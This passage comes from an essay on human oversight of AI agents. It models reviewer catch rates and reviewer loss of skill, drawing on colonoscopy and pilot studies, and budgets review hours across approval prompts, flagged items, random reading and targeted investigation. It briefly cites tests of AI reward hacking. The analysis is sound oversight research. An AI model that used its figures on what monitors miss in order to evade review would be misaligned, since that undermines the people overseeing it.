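The earlier calculation assumed that one release in 20 is bad and that testers flag 69% of bad releases and 31% of good ones. At those rates, if one tester could trigger a hold, 100 releases would produce about 33 holds, of which 3.5 would be justified. If two out of three testers had to agree, there would be about 25 holds, of which 3.9 would be justified. The second rule catches slightly more problems and causes fewer delays, provided that the testers make different mistakes.

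At five releases a year, the company would lose between two and three days a year and have one justified hold about every five years. That is a small loss if even one in several of those investigations prevents a serious failure. The rule would be much harder to defend for a team that releases every day.

### Losing the skill to work without AI

All of these measures depend on reviewers who can still recognise bad work. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published evidence from Poland that regular use of AI may weaken this ability. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres who had started using software that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. In examinations done without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) 28.4% of the time in the three months before the software was introduced and 22.4%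 in the three months after.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study was observational, that the patients before and after differed, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Some of the differences between patients should have hidden a decline. For example, the later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. But the average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so the doctors seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the season or a general trend could explain the drop. Its search found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

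*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

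| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no reliable change between the first phase and the last in either group. Inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software but did not reliably keep the gain.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a moderate decline in the odds of finding a growth would fit both. For experienced doctors in Norway, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in those odds to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall, with a margin of error from 11% to 47%. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, so any loss may fade once doctors stop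 using the software. That would do little to help AI companies, whose reviewers will go on using AI every day.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion essay, makes the same case by comparing reviewers to pilots, who have to practise flying without the autopilot. Research on pilots suggests that such practice should especially exercise the thinking the work requires. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they rarely did so. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

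For someone who reviews coding agents, the equivalent of steering is probably writing code by hand, and the equivalent of navigating is working out from raw records what a program is doing and why. If reviewers lose skills the way the pilots did, the second skill needs more of the practice time. One day a month without AI would take about 5% of a reviewer's hours. Comparing planted tests on that day with similar tests from the start of the job would show whether the reviewer was losing skill.

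### Whether serendipity can be designed

Some of the changes above are deliberate attempts to produce serendipity, which means finding something valuable while looking for something else. Research suggests that scientists often get unexpected results but rarely follow them up at first. In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings in molecular biology laboratories. More than half of the results he and Jonathan Fugelsang analysed were unexpected. The scientists usually blamed their method first, and they started looking for a new explanation mainly when the surprise kept coming back. Colleagues with different backgrounds often helped them find one.

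Organisations can arrange for such colleagues to meet. At Harvard Medical School, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned researchers to rooms for a 90-minute session on possible projects. Pairs who shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. This shows that organisations can increase chance meetings and the attempts to collaborate that follow, but not that the meetings led to discoveries.

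High-reliability organisations do dangerous work with few serious accidents. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying them in the 1980s, in settings such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits these organisations share. Staff treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations and let the person who knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank.

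In a well-known story from this research, a sailor on an aircraft carrier reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent airborne aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched. Although the report was expensive and embarrassing, the officers commended the sailor at a ceremony the next day so that everyone would see it rewarded.

But these researchers chose organisations because they had good records, so their work can't show how many others had the same habits and still suffered disasters. The records can also mislead. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan found a long series of dangerous near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, which had never had an accidental detonation. He argued that people in such organisations have strong reasons to hide or play down their failures. Aircraft carrier crews also learn exactly what is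 normal by repeating similar operations thousands of times, whereas AI companies may replace the system they are watching every few weeks.

The case for designing serendipity is therefore weaker than its success stories suggest. A company can have more people run into odd behaviour and make them less likely to drop it, but it can't plan which unknown problems they will discover, and they may discover none for years. These measures make most sense when they take little effort or have another purpose, as a reporting button and daily use of the product do. A company that has to choose between giving everyone generous free time and paying somebody to read unflagged transcripts should start with the reading, because it can at least count what the reader finds.

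### How to spend 100 hours

A rough budget shows how the choices compare. Suppose that a company's agents produce a million records a month and that 1,000 of these contain an anomaly the pipeline has missed. This is a hundred times the number in the earlier worked example, and it would suit a common fault better than a rare disaster. The company has 100 hours of reviewers' time and splits them equally between four tasks:

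- Approving prompts takes 10 seconds each, and every prompt belongs to a different record. Reviewers catch 5% of the missed anomalies they see, as in Anthropic's test.
- Clearing a flagged item takes 5 minutes. By definition, none of these items is a pipeline miss.
- Reading a random unflagged record takes 1 minute, and readers catch 70% of the anomalies they see.
- Investigating a record takes 15 minutes, with the same 70% catch rate. Investigators choose records that are 10 times as likely as random ones to contain a missed anomaly.

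Follow-through is 90% for all four.

| Task (25 hours each) | Records seen | Exposure | Expected extra catches | Hours per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | 9,000 | 0.9% | 0.41 | 62 |
| Flagged items | 300 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Random unflagged records | 1,500 | 0.15% | 0.95 | 26 |
| Open investigation | 100 | 0.1% | 0.63 | 40 |

The total is about two extra catches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work time a missed anomaly loses. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the break-even rule for a simpler task, in which a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses 10 hours. Checking then saves time if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. By the same logic, random reading saves time in this budget if a missed anomaly loses the company more than about 26 hours of work.

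The most important assumption is how well investigators choose their records. An investigation takes 15 times as long as a quick reading, so at equal catch rates it catches more anomalies per hour only if the chosen records are more than 15 times as likely as random ones to contain a missed anomaly. The next table compares the equal split with a plan that drops approval prompts and gives 20 hours to flagged items, 20 to random records and 60 to investigation.

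| Chosen records, compared with random ones | Extra catches, equal split | Extra catches, mostly investigation |
|---|---|---|
| No more likely to contain a miss | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 10 times as likely | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 50 times as likely | 4.5 | 8.3 |

*Counting the Bandages* offers limited evidence of what reviewers can achieve. An AI reviewer that could look up only one line of a financial statement chose the faulty line 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. That is about twice as good as chance, but there were so few lines that even a perfect reviewer would have done only about seven times as well as chance. In a large set of records, a specific question can beat chance by much more. Choosing runs by test environment could have done so in Anthropic's hacking tests.

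Two other assumptions could change the ranking. If reviewers caught 12% of missed anomalies in approval prompts instead of 5%, approving prompts would do as well as random reading. Quick readers might also catch fewer anomalies than assumed, because one minute is very short for a long agent session. If they caught only 35%, investigators would need records just 7.5 times as likely to contain an anomaly, so investigation would come out ahead at 10 times. Changing the number of missed anomalies raises or lowers every figure but doesn't affect the ranking.

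Somebody has to clear the flagged items, and investigators run out of good leads, so the company can't put every hour into the task with the best rate, even if the arithmetic alone implies it should. Random reading also gives the company a baseline for judging its investigators. After four months of the equal split, it would expect about four catches from random reading. It would expect three from investigation if the chosen records were 10 times as likely as random ones to contain a miss, and 13 if they were 50 times as likely. The difference between three and four is too small to show which task is better, but if the rates are that close, it hardly matters how the hours are divided.
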